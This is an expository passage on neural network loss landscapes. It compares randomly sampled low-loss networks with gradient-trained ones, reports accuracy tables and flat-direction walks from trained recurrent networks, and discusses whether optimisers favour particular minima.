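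Guessing weights becomes impossible as the training set grows. If each guess had a one in ten chance of classifying each image correctly, fitting 600 images would take about 10⁶⁰⁰ guesses. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) instead estimates how many weight vectors have each combination of training and test accuracy, in networks whose weights are all +1 or −1. Its algorithm flips a few weights at a time and adds a penalty to each accuracy combination it visits, which makes it less likely to return there. Once it visits all the combinations about equally often, the accumulated penalties show how common each one is.

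The table shows results for the smallest of their three networks, which has 75,958 weights. The "typical" network is the most common kind among those that fit every training image.

| Images | Training set size | Test accuracy: typical | Test accuracy: gradient descent | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 1.7 |
| Digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 2.0 |
| Digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 2.2 |
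| Clothing | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 1.7 |
| Clothing | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 1.6 |
| Clothing | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 1.4 |

Pakman and colleagues emphasise that the gap in accuracy generally shrinks as the training set grows. They suggest that this reconciles Peleg and Hein's results with a study of larger training sets, in which typical low-loss networks often generalised as well as carefully trained ones. The trend is less clear in the error rates. On digits, the typical network made 1.7 times as many errors as the trained one with 30 training images and 2.2 times as many with 600. Gradient descent still had a substantial advantage with the largest training set tested, and the results may not carry over to networks with continuous weights.

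Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved that if a small ReLU network can explain the data, a network drawn at random from all the larger ones that fit the data will probably generalise, given enough examples. This is because the larger network can contain the small one, while its other units contribute almost nothing. Suppose each layer has 1,000 units and the small network needs ten of them. The weights into those ten must be nearly right, including the ones that shut out the other 990 units in the layer before, but these are only 10,000 of the layer's million weights, and the rest are largely free. A solution that memorises the data in a complicated way has to fix more weights, so it takes up much less volume in weight space and is less likely to be drawn.

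This result is about volume, and gradient training does not necessarily sample solutions in proportion to their volume. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that in a simpler model, matrix factorisation, guessing generalises worse as the width grows, and that gradient descent does better than guessing in some cases. Guessing generalises better with depth in that model, but it got worse with depth in Peleg and Hein's experiments.

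### Walking away from a trained network

Another way to find solutions that training misses is to start from a trained network and explore. Huang and colleagues did this by moving its weights along flat directions, which barely affect the outputs. They chose the direction of each step either at random or to make the internal representations as different as possible from the original network's.

Their small recurrent networks had 4,611 weights and learned to remember the latest signal on each of three channels. About 96% of the directions around a trained network were flat by one threshold, and 37% were flat by a threshold ten thousand times stricter. No natural gap separated flat directions from steep ones, so neither figure gives the true dimension of the solution set.

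The trained network stored each of its eight possible memories as a pattern of activity that did not change until the next signal. After a random walk, the activity drifted instead, but it stayed within eight separate regions and the output remained correct. Walks directed toward different representations led to still other arrangements.

Huang and colleagues then compared 470 networks: ten trained networks, the networks reached by walking from each of those ten, and forty more independently trained networks. In weight space, each of the ten starting networks formed a group with the networks reached from it, and none of the reached networks was closer to another starting network than to its own. In representation space, all fifty independently trained networks nearly coincided, while the networks reached by steered walks spread far beyond them in many directions.

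The groups in weight space are unsurprising, because every walk starts at one network and moves in small steps. Independent networks can also be far apart in weight space just because their hidden units are in a different order. The measure of representation ignores this order, and its results are more informative. Fifty independent runs found nearly the same internal solution, even though very different ones existed within a short walk of each network.

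When Huang and colleagues resumed ordinary training from these alternatives, at the ends of steered walks, the weights moved only a little in 8,000 steps, and the networks kept their unusual properties instead of returning to the usual solution. Gradient training can therefore remain at solutions that it seldom or never finds from a random start. Fifty runs are too few to tell "seldom" from "never", since a type of solution reached by 5% of runs would have about an 8% chance of not appearing.

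Some of the alternatives matched the original on ordinary inputs but were less robust. One lost its memories sooner when signals were rare, and another recovered less well when its activity was disturbed. But the solutions that training misses are not always worse. In a different task, where a simulated fly has to find the source of a smell, a walk led to a better strategy. The original policy surged into the plume. The new one followed the plume's edge, earned a similar reward under the training conditions, and did better when the smell was sparse or the wind changed direction.

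Changing the training objective can also let training reach solutions it would otherwise miss. Huang and colleagues alternated steered walks with training new networks from random starts, adding a penalty for dynamics similar to those of earlier networks. Each new network still performed the task, but it resembled every earlier network less than two ordinarily trained networks resemble each other.

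### Are good minima everywhere, or is the optimiser selective?

Large networks are easy to train. This may be because good minima are so common that almost any search finds one, or because the optimiser tends to reach a particular subset of them and misses most of the others. The second explanation holds for the binary perceptron, where almost all solutions are isolated but the algorithms that succeed find solutions in rare clusters.

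In ordinary networks, low-loss weight vectors do not fill weight space, as the estimate for Pythia 31M shows. But in Peleg and Hein's experiments, nearly every random start led to a network that fitted all the training images. Good solutions can be "everywhere" in the sense that they are downhill from almost any starting point, even if they occupy a negligible share of the volume. This is probably why training succeeds so reliably in networks with spare capacity, though the failure of Gamst and Walker's small network shows that success isn't guaranteed.

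If the landscape alone determined which good solutions training reaches, different optimisers would find similar ones. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* reports that eleven gradient methods and two others all trained an image classifier that generalised far better than a linear model. This supports the landscape explanation, but the methods still differed, and Yu and Morozov's two optimisers reached solutions at different distances from the centre. Peleg and Hein's gain of almost 13 percentage points from smaller starting weights is stronger evidence that training favours some solutions over others, because the architecture and the data stayed the same.

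The most direct test compares how often training and random sampling produce each function. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) describes training between 10,000 and a million networks until each fits the training set, then counting how often each pattern of predicted test labels appears. The counts were broadly similar to those expected from random networks that fit the data. But Peleg and Hein point out the calculation for random networks assumed infinite width, so the agreement may not hold for narrower networks.

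A similar test could use minima instead of functions. Scherlis and Belrose propose estimating the volume of starting points that lead to a given trained behaviour, which is almost exactly the probability that training produces it. If the volume of starting points for each behaviour were proportional to its low-loss volume, the low-loss volumes would be enough to explain what training finds. If two behaviours had equal low-loss volumes but far more starting points led to one of them, the difference would have to come from the optimiser and the slopes that lead to each.
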